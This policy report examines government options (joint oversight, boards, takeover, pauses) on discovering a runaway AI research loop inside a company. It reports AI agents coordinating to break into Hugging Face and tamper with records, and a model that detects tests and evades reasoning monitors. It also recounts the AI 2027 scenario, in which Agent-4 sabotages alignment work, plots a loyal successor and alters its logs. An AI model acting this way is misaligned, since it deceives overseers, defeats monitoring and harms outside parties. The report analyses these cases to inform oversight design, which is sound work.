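# What a Government Could Do on Discovering an Intelligence Explosion Inside an AI Company

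## What a government would find out, and how fast it would have to act

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about such machines in the 1950s and 1960s. This report considers what happens if a government learns that an intelligence explosion has begun inside one company, which has released none of this work to the public, and officials have days or weeks to decide what to do. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a discovery, so planners rely on projections and on a growing set of measurements from companies where AI systems already do part of the research.

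### How the research could feed on itself

AI research is mostly digital work. People think of changes, write code, run experiments on large banks of chips and read the results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out what could happen if AI systems took over all of this work. More than twenty people wrote the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of its rival Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are automating their own research, so they have inside knowledge of the subject and also a stake in it.

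The process starts when a company builds a system that can do an expert researcher's job. The company can then run as many copies as its chips allow. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and a model uses about half a million on a research task of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. They assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. Their estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even the low end is two million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The copies help build a better system, which the company then puts to work, so the next round begins with a larger or more capable workforce.

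Chan and colleagues concentrate on gains in software because a better training method can go back into the research almost at once. Better chips could feed the same loop, but only slowly, because the manufacturing and construction take years.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. In the model used by Chan and colleagues, software quality A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI systems do all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues take average values from earlier work on three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means that each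 doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then research would run at more than ten times today's pace, and a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

That result is fragile. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for r includes values below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, which probably makes software's contribution look larger than it was. And the model leaves out things that could slow a real company: experiments need chips, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues judged in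 September 2026 that productivity gains had not reached the necessary threshold, though they thought the newest systems were probably getting close.

### Why outsiders might see nothing

Outsiders can see a company adding hardware, because that requires construction and deliveries. They may not notice a gain in software, which can come with the same buildings, the same chips and no new product. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, drew attention to this problem. It covers internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own AI systems, including unreleased ones, for work inside the company. The most advanced systems exist inside companies first. A company whose system can do the work of its scarcest employees has a reason not to share it, because a company that is ahead can use such a system to get further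 ahead. Stix and colleagues expected developers to use some of their strongest systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems remained in service.

Events at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, illustrate this on a small scale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi comments on an outside study of the company and points out that someone who looked only at its public models could argue that its rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump, but that the acceleration is clear once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the general problem in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that policymakers have trouble getting a clear sense of the speed of research because most of it happens inside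 the companies.

### What the measurements show so far

Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. According to the company's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Yet in September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These findings are compatible because an AI system can take over many tasks while the slow ones that remain limit the overall pace.

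METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, soon superseded the earlier finding about pace. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was also quite uncertain about that figure.

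These numbers are uncertain. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take much of the judgment on trust. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That answers only part of the objection, because a company also spends computing power on experiments and on running copies of its models.

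Even taken at face value, a doubling is well short of years of progress in months. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants and that people still direct the work. They also estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this figure as very weak evidence. However, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

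A government could also hear of the change late because the company noticed it late. In a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, though it had not placed any current model past that threshold. It also admitted that it had not always recognised earlier accelerations promptly and might miss future ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already passed its early-warning threshold.

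This applies to OpenAI as well as Anthropic. On 17 November, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### What a month's review costs

Officials who receive such news will want to investigate before they act. If research runs at m times its ordinary pace and they take D days, the company will make m × D days' worth of ordinary progress before the investigation ends. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured a company's research running at five or ten times its ordinary pace.

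| Length of review | Progress at 2 times the pace | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14 days | 35 days | 70 days |
| 30 days | 60 days | 150 days | 300 days |
| 90 days | 180 days | 450 days | 900 days |

A constant m is an optimistic assumption, because the pace of progress rises during an intelligence explosion. If m rose evenly from 2 to 10 over a 30-day review, it would average 6, and the company would make 180 days of ordinary progress before the review ended.

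METR's visit is a real but mild example. It lasted 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. At 1.9 times the old rate, that is about 148 days of progress. Anthropic finished training at least one new unreleased model during the visit, so the most advanced system had changed by the time the reviewers left.

Governments do not speed up to match faster technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier. Routine procedures would also be too slow. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public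 notice of its advisory meetings, and at ten times the pace, 150 days' worth of progress would happen during the notice period alone.

The multiplication overstates the danger in one respect, because it counts progress in the laboratory and much of the outside world moves more slowly. New weapons and medicines still need factories, materials and physical trials. Cyberattacks need very little of that, so the time officials have depends on what the new systems are good at.

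Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare before they learn of an intelligence explosion. They recommend standing emergency plans for extreme AI progress, covering a loss of control over AI systems, conflict between states and sudden damage to the labour market. They also want governments to work out, with companies and data centre operators, how to halt particular AI research workloads. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues had asked companies and governments to draw up emergency procedures together in advance. If officials start writing a plan only on the day of discovery, the company will have replaced the systems it covers by the time they finish.

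### Three different discoveries

Three different situations could produce the same graph of rising capability, and a response that suits one could be useless or harmful in another.

In the mildest case, the systems seem to be under control, and the problem is that progress is very fast. AI could help people design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus copies itself, while people have to make, ship and inject each dose of a vaccine. Officials need information and time to prepare, and the company may well be willing to help them get both.

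Signs that the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their operators did not intend, would be a much worse discovery. Stix and colleagues worry most about systems that hide such aims while working on their own successors, because the flaw could pass into the next generation. Officials would have to restrict or stop internal deployment, because blocking a public release would not address this danger. They would also have reason to distrust research the systems had already produced. A crude form of the problem appeared in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Governments learned of the attack only afterward.

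Telling these two situations apart is hard, because any judgment that the AI "seems to be under control" rests on tests and monitoring. OpenAI found, in results reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Pachocki wrote in September, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Clean test results would therefore reassure a government less than it might hope.

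The remaining possibility is that the systems do what they are told, and the people instructing them are using them to gain power. Those people might be the company's leaders, a faction of its staff or a group inside the state. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers, and the possibility that automation would reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize power. Working quietly with the company's management is sensible in the mildest case, but here it could mean warning the culprits. Taking the systems away from them would give the same power to whoever receives the systems. Chan and colleagues add that a government with badly designed emergency powers could slow every company except a favoured one.

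### The courses open to a government

Five main courses are open, and a government could combine several of them:

- It could set up a joint oversight committee, a body of government and company representatives with a say over the most advanced work, while the company keeps ownership.
- It could take control, whether by owning the company (nationalization), by directing its decisions through contracts, orders, licences or shareholdings (soft nationalization), or by guarding its buildings, networks, staff access and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, while the company goes on running the research (a security takeover).
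- It could order a pause, which might cover training, internal deployment, release or all three.
- It could help the company go faster, in order to protect its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the same capability.
- It could contact the rival government, to warn it, to reassure it or to propose limits that both sides would accept.

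## The case for joint government and company oversight

When officials learn of an intelligence explosion, nearly everyone who understands the system will work for the company. These employees trained it, have seen it fail and know which test results to distrust. Supporters of joint oversight want them to keep working on it. The company would still own and run the research, but officials would get a vote on the few most important decisions, such as whether a new model may begin designing its successor.

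Joint oversight needs little new law if the company consents, because the government and the company can write it into a contract. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes such an arrangement. The US government already has a contract with OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the AI race, and amends it to create an Oversight Committee. Congress does not have to pass a statute, and no judge has to rule on whether the president may seize a company.

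OpenBrain has reasons to agree to joint oversight. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a friendly White House can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down the company's competitors. Its owners would also find a committee much easier to accept than losing the company.

Oversight that the company agrees to also helps keep its staff. In AI 2027, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest. The episode is fictional, but it illustrates a real weakness. Only 200 OpenBrain employees are in the closed group working on its most advanced systems, and ten of those are alignment researchers. If five of the ten quit over a change of management, only five would remain to judge whether the system was deceiving everyone.

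The best argument for a shared committee is that it divides control of the systems. If the company acts alone, its chief executive is in charge of them, while a full state takeover could put the president in charge. If every major order needs votes from both sides, neither can secretly use the systems for private ends. This matters most if officials discover that someone in the company or the government is already trying to do so.

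### The Oversight Committee in the scenario

By September 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing OpenBrain's research, and the company makes about a year of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. Its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, performance on some alignment tasks improves, as if the model had been sabotaging that work. Tools that read its internal activity pick up thoughts of deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. Each finding could be a fluke. The government sets up the committee only after a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, even though 50 officials already belong to the closed group.

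The members are OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. The worried researchers ask them to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese company is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which the work continues at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring.

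The story has two endings from this point. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory its copies share, so they have to write to each other in English that people can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The researchers question isolated copies about their earlier research, and the copies contradict each other. It turns out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries it meant to use to make its successor loyal to itself. The company shuts it down and builds a model whose reasoning people can follow, though the new model speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running with quick fixes. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4, and people permanently lose control.

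The same committee could therefore decide either way on the same evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the disastrous ending first because it seemed more plausible to them, and they found the good one harder to write. They also warn that the slower ending is a forecast based on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they do not recommend it as a plan. Their group proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

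In the slower ending, the committee gains power. It adds the heads of rival companies and soon has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its formal orders to the AI systems outrank those of any individual leader. Changes to the Spec, the document that sets out how the systems should behave, need its approval. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the models, which makes it hard for any of them to ask a model for help plotting against the rest.

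### A board that can refuse permission

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives a more detailed design for oversight. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. She assumes that the government has already taken direct control of AGI development, which is a much bigger step than setting up a joint committee. Most of the measures she proposes would still suit a company that kept its owners, but they would need a different legal basis.

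The central part of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. The board would decide whether staff may train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether they may use a finished model for particular kinds of research. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. Appointments could follow the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Department of Energy can reject that board's recommendations, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to make her board's decisions final.

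The board would review a new model before its main training, before the further training that refines it, before anyone uses it inside the project, and whenever it is due to get more data, computing power or access to other systems. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The board would need a supermajority to let the model proceed, but only a simple majority for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as changing the reporting rules.

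Some pauses in training would start without a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to define in advance which capabilities force a halt, and to set a lower threshold for reporting them, so that leaders hear of a danger before the model reaches it. Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run by going to a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Toyota gives everyone on its production lines a similar power to stop the line. The employee might then have to give the project's audit and risk teams a written justification within the hour, and the board and a senior official would hear of a credible threat a few hours later. An employee who wanted the project to fail could abuse this power, so anything longer than a brief halt would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

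The auditors would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, while the risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the risk team out of management decisions because people who have to trade safety against other goals may distort the estimate.

Employees who disagree with a decision could take their objection to a three-person panel from outside their chain of command, as staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. They could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and they could appeal. Many government dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear a complaint, but this panel would have to resolve it. Existing law might not protect these employees well, because it covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", and a researcher who suspects a model of lying may be unable to prove that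 such a danger exists. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody can yet build a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Before a company agrees to share decisions under her rules, it should understand that it might have to pause.

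### What companies have agreed to since September 2026

Neither body exists. The closest real arrangements are voluntary and give outsiders information but no vote. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies as the first step of a plan to slow the field. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged that his company would do the same.

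Anthropic announced its version on 15 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and as much access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. No other organisation has this much access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

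In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The important difference here is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, while METR's researchers have no such authority behind them.

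OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

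President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had signed that one-page document on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The document has no legal force, but the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

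Unlike the similar-sounding committee in the scenario, the Accord's board committee is made up of company directors, and the other layers of control give officials no seat either. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating federal policy and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027). Neither task gives the force a say over a company's research.

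Two examples suggest that joint oversight takes weeks to set up, even when companies volunteer. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after Amodei's proposal, although the two organisations had already worked together on several reviews. OpenAI signed its agreements 65 days after Altman's pledge. If research were running at ten times its ordinary pace, those delays would allow 330 and 650 days' worth of ordinary progress. A government could have a committee working within days only if it had the contract, the members and their security clearances ready beforehand.

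### One decision under four arrangements

Suppose a company has finished training a new model and wants it to run the next round of research.

| Arrangement | Who holds the information | Who can refuse | What a tied vote does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee in the scenario | The company's researchers, who brief the members | A majority of the committee | No rule given |
| Board for a government project | The technical teams, with separate audit and risk teams | Any minority large enough to prevent a supermajority | Keeps the model off |
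| METR's researchers inside Anthropic | The company, which shares most of it | The company | No vote |
| White House Accord | The company and the evaluator it picks | The company | No voting rule |

A tie is realistic, since the scenario's vote was 6–4 and one change of mind would have made it 5–5. The result would then depend on the wording of the motion. A tie would leave the model running if members were voting on whether to stop it, but would keep it off if they were voting on whether to start it. Requiring a supermajority to start the model would resolve ties in favour of caution. With a two-thirds threshold, a committee of ten would need seven votes, so even a 6–4 vote in favour of the new model would fail.

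Under that rule, last month's model keeps doing research while the committee argues about the new one, and a long deadlock could give the company time to train something better with it. Any agreement therefore has to specify what the older systems may do in the meantime. One possible compromise is OpenBrain's first move in the slower ending, which was to lock the shared memory. This made Agent-4 less dangerous without stopping its work.

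### Members who know only what the company tells them

Government members can't use a veto well unless they can judge the request, and they would rely heavily on the company's account to do so. The arrangements made so far only partly solve this problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access but doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed.

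Anthropic also withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture from the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks of architectural details, because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but tries to share them when the stakes justify it. Those details could be the most important facts for the decision above. In the scenario, people cannot follow Agent-4's reasoning partly because its architecture gives it a working memory made of numbers instead of words.

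Supporters of joint oversight have two good replies. First, officials with security clearances could insist on seeing material withheld from the public, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. Second, the company's staff will disagree among themselves. In the scenario, the warning comes from OpenBrain's own safety researchers, and both camps brief the committee. A protected channel for dissent lets officials hear from the camp that management would prefer to keep quiet.

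Those replies assume that the records are accurate. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) varies the same story by having the Department of Energy obtain the complete logs and memories of Agent-4 and a rival model, then use each model to test the other. The results are still ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs and cast suspicion on its rival. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, judging that it is more likely than not to be misaligned. This is fiction, but OpenAI's agents attempted the same kind of tampering in the Hugging Face attack. Members of a real committee might have to vote on whether a model is probably misaligned, with no prospect of getting better evidence in time.

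### Capture by the company or the president

A joint committee might consist of five executives and five officials whom the president can dismiss. The company could come to dominate it without doing anything improper, because its executives know the subject, have money at stake and arrive with a finished plan, as OpenBrain's chief executive does with the compromise. The president could dominate it even more easily. He or she would already have the officials' five votes and would need only one executive's, which could be won with the same favours that persuaded the company to cooperate, such as slowing down its competitors.

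Senate confirmation and a limit on members from one party would make the board harder to capture. But confirmation takes time, so these protections help only if the board exists before the crisis. A supermajority rule works from the first day, because a president or company that controlled six of the ten votes still could not start a new model. However, the rule would also let a president with only four votes keep one company's model switched off indefinitely. If the board covered only that company, a favoured competitor could then catch up.

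Hastings-Woodhouse would also narrow the board's role to make it less worth capturing. The board would judge only whether a step is technically safe, and leave diplomacy and the strategic use of AI to others. She admits that the boundary is blurred, since members who fear a rival country may accept more risk without noticing.

### A few people in control of a decisive technology

Even if nobody captures the committee and the AI systems follow instructions, ten or twenty people control the most powerful technology in the world. In the scenario, this becomes a problem during the 2028 presidential election. By then the committee's model could be the best campaign adviser anyone has ever had, and the members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because any member could go to the press. The opposition candidate argues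 that Congress should control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this. The election is reasonably fair, but only because the committee chose to keep it fair.

In the scenario, the committee members must eventually either hand their power to democratic institutions or use it to end democracy, and which they do is left open. Members who broke the law while gaining power would have a personal reason to keep it, since an investigation might expose them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect ordinary people to work out who is really in charge by asking their own AI systems, unless the committee allows the public only systems that conceal it.

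Supporters can fairly answer that twenty people who can read each other's logs are safer than a chief executive or a president whom nobody can check. The scenario's committee also has its AI systems trained to refuse to help with unapproved changes to their successors' goals. But shared logs protect the public only while the members distrust one another, because if they all decide to keep their power, everyone who can read the logs has a reason to stay silent.

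Someone outside the committee therefore needs to be able to end its authority, and in the United States, Congress is the obvious candidate. Ordinary reporting would be too slow. The Defense Department sends its inspector general's findings to Congress every six months, and if progress ran at ten times its ordinary pace, five years' worth would happen between reports. It could work better to have the committee's powers expire after a few weeks unless Congress voted to renew them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect Congress to be too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to intervene on its own initiative. With an expiry date in the original contract, the committee's powers would end if Congress failed to act, though the company would then be back in sole charge of the systems.

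## The case for taking control of the lab

Supporters of a takeover think the state has to control the AI systems physically, or at least have the final say over them. A joint oversight committee can vote on what a company does with its systems, but they stay in the company's data centres, protected by the company's own security. If a foreign intelligence service has already copied the model weights, a vote to slow down would restrain the company but not that service. Supporters disagree about how much of the company the state needs to take over.

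### What the state gains at each step

A government might want five things from the company: the weights, the computers that run them, the staff, the research secrets that would let someone build the next system, and the right to decide what happens next. It can get some of these without the others.

A security takeover is the most limited step because the company still chooses the experiments. Soft nationalization would give the government some control over such decisions. A contract might let officials stop a training run, or a licence might require their permission for each new use of a model. The state could also hold a golden share, which carries a veto over certain company decisions. President Trump already has one in U.S. Steel, as the Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* notes. Staff can still resign even after full nationalization.

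| Step | Weights and computers | Staff | Research secrets | Right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security takeover | The state guards them and the company uses them | The state screens them and the company employs them | Better protected, but still the company's | The company, except over access |
| Control by contract, order or licence | The company keeps them, and the state gets whatever access the terms give | The company | The state sees what the terms cover | The state, on the matters listed |
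| Small shareholding without votes | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Nationalization | The state | The state employs those who stay | The state gets the records, but not what departing staff know | The state |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" hides the most important questions: who holds the systems, who can use them, and who has the final say over their release. By that standard, public stakes in AI companies, the form of state ownership that American politicians discussed most in 2026, would do little in an emergency. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Trump said in June that his team would "look into" public stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax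 on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*).

These plans are mainly about sharing the profits. Kalash wants any public stake to be passive, with limited or suspended voting rights, and held by a separate fund. Otherwise, a government that profits from a company might hesitate to investigate it. This safeguard is sensible in ordinary times, but a passive stake wouldn't let the government stop a training run.

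### Stolen weights and the argument for a security takeover

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, makes the most detailed case that companies cannot protect this technology alone. Harris and Harris spent a year investigating and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former members of special forces. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

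Harris and Harris argue that if China can copy each advance soon after an American company makes it, going faster helps both countries. They describe a sequence that intelligence veterans considered a real possibility. An American lab gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China notices and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. It then sabotages the American project in ways that look like accidents, while its own companies finish building superintelligence. US agencies could be the last to know, because the law restricts their spying on American companies but doesn't stop China from doing it.

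Insiders make the labs harder to secure. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at the American labs are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing pressures people with family or money in China, including US citizens. Companies also have little incentive to improve security. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company understood the threat and accepted it, because slower progress would make it lose the race while poor security would bring only mild punishment.

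Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources and parts of the report are redacted, so readers cannot check the claim that every lab has been penetrated. The argument about incentives is easier to accept because it follows from the race between the companies and does not depend on secret sources.

The research organisation RAND published a scale in 2024 that helps make the argument more precise. It ranks the protection of model weights by the attackers it should defeat:

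- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who look for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops organised criminal groups and ordinary insiders.
- Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5 stops those states even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

An intelligence explosion would surely be a top priority for a rival state, so the company would need level 5. The leading companies were well short of it in spring 2025. Harris and Harris found gaps that would let a competent adversary take sensitive research easily, which is incompatible with level 4. Anthropic strengthened its protections that May, but its security standard did not aim to stop states that targeted the company specifically. Companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which level they meet today. A government that had just learned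 of an intelligence explosion would need to demand a full security assessment at once.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a private company probably cannot defend itself against an all-out effort by China. He expects level 5 protection to require help from the intelligence agencies and, eventually, government guards at the data centres.

But a takeover could not provide that protection within days. Harris and Harris say that many of the necessary measures would take months or years, partly because American data centres depend on Chinese components that could hide surveillance tools. In the first week, the government could put guards on the doors, cut the number of people with access and watch the network for large transfers. These steps would make theft harder, but a spy who still had access might succeed.

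### Who should command a decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner wants the government to do much more than provide guards. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thinks the companies will "voluntarily" merge under heavy pressure, or work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and he doesn't expect soldiers to seize the labs.

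His main argument is that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and no democracy would let a company's chief executive command its nuclear arsenal. Americans rely on courts, elections, and officers who refuse illegal orders to keep the government in check, not on giving companies nuclear weapons. Those checks have all lasted far longer than any AI company's governance rules.

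Aschenbrenner also argues that a single national project would be safer. Competing companies might race through an intelligence explosion even if each would prefer to slow down, whereas a national project could use part of its lead to check whether its systems were safe. He doesn't trust ordinary regulation to do this, because officials would have to make life-or-death choices from ambiguous evidence that changed every week. He admits that the government might also handle this badly, but he thinks leaving the job to startups is worse.

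Dubach checked a set of Aschenbrenner's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that, by 21 May 2026, most of the technical ones were right or on track but most of the political ones were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry for national defence, to start such a project. Some of the predictions have deadlines in 2027 or 2028. But Aschenbrenner expected officials to need a couple of years to build a working project, and he warned that starting in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be far more chaotic. His essay is therefore a better argument for preparing a takeover early than for improvising one after the discovery.

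Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, reaches a similar conclusion from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He points out that some people building it believe it could kill everyone, and that outsiders can't tell whether such warnings are honest or meant to raise the companies' value. He regards control of AI as a question of sovereignty, so he thinks the public has to win. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that the owners should get nothing for their companies and suggested that the government use the Defense Production Act.

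Ackerman and Aschenbrenner would put different people in charge. Aschenbrenner wants the national security agencies to run the project, while Ackerman complains that the AI companies are already embedding themselves in those agencies. A seizure by the Pentagon would satisfy Ackerman's demand that the owners lose control, but it might strengthen the institutions he distrusts. Any plan to take control "for the public" therefore has to specify which officials would command the systems and who could remove them.

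### Why partial control looks likelier than a new Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started with a small research field that had almost no customers. AI now involves tens of thousands of people and more than a trillion dollars of private money. At Google, Microsoft and Meta, the AI labs are tightly connected to the rest of the business, so the state couldn't take the lab without disrupting services that millions of people use. Full nationalization would also break sharply with decades of American policy that favoured private competition.

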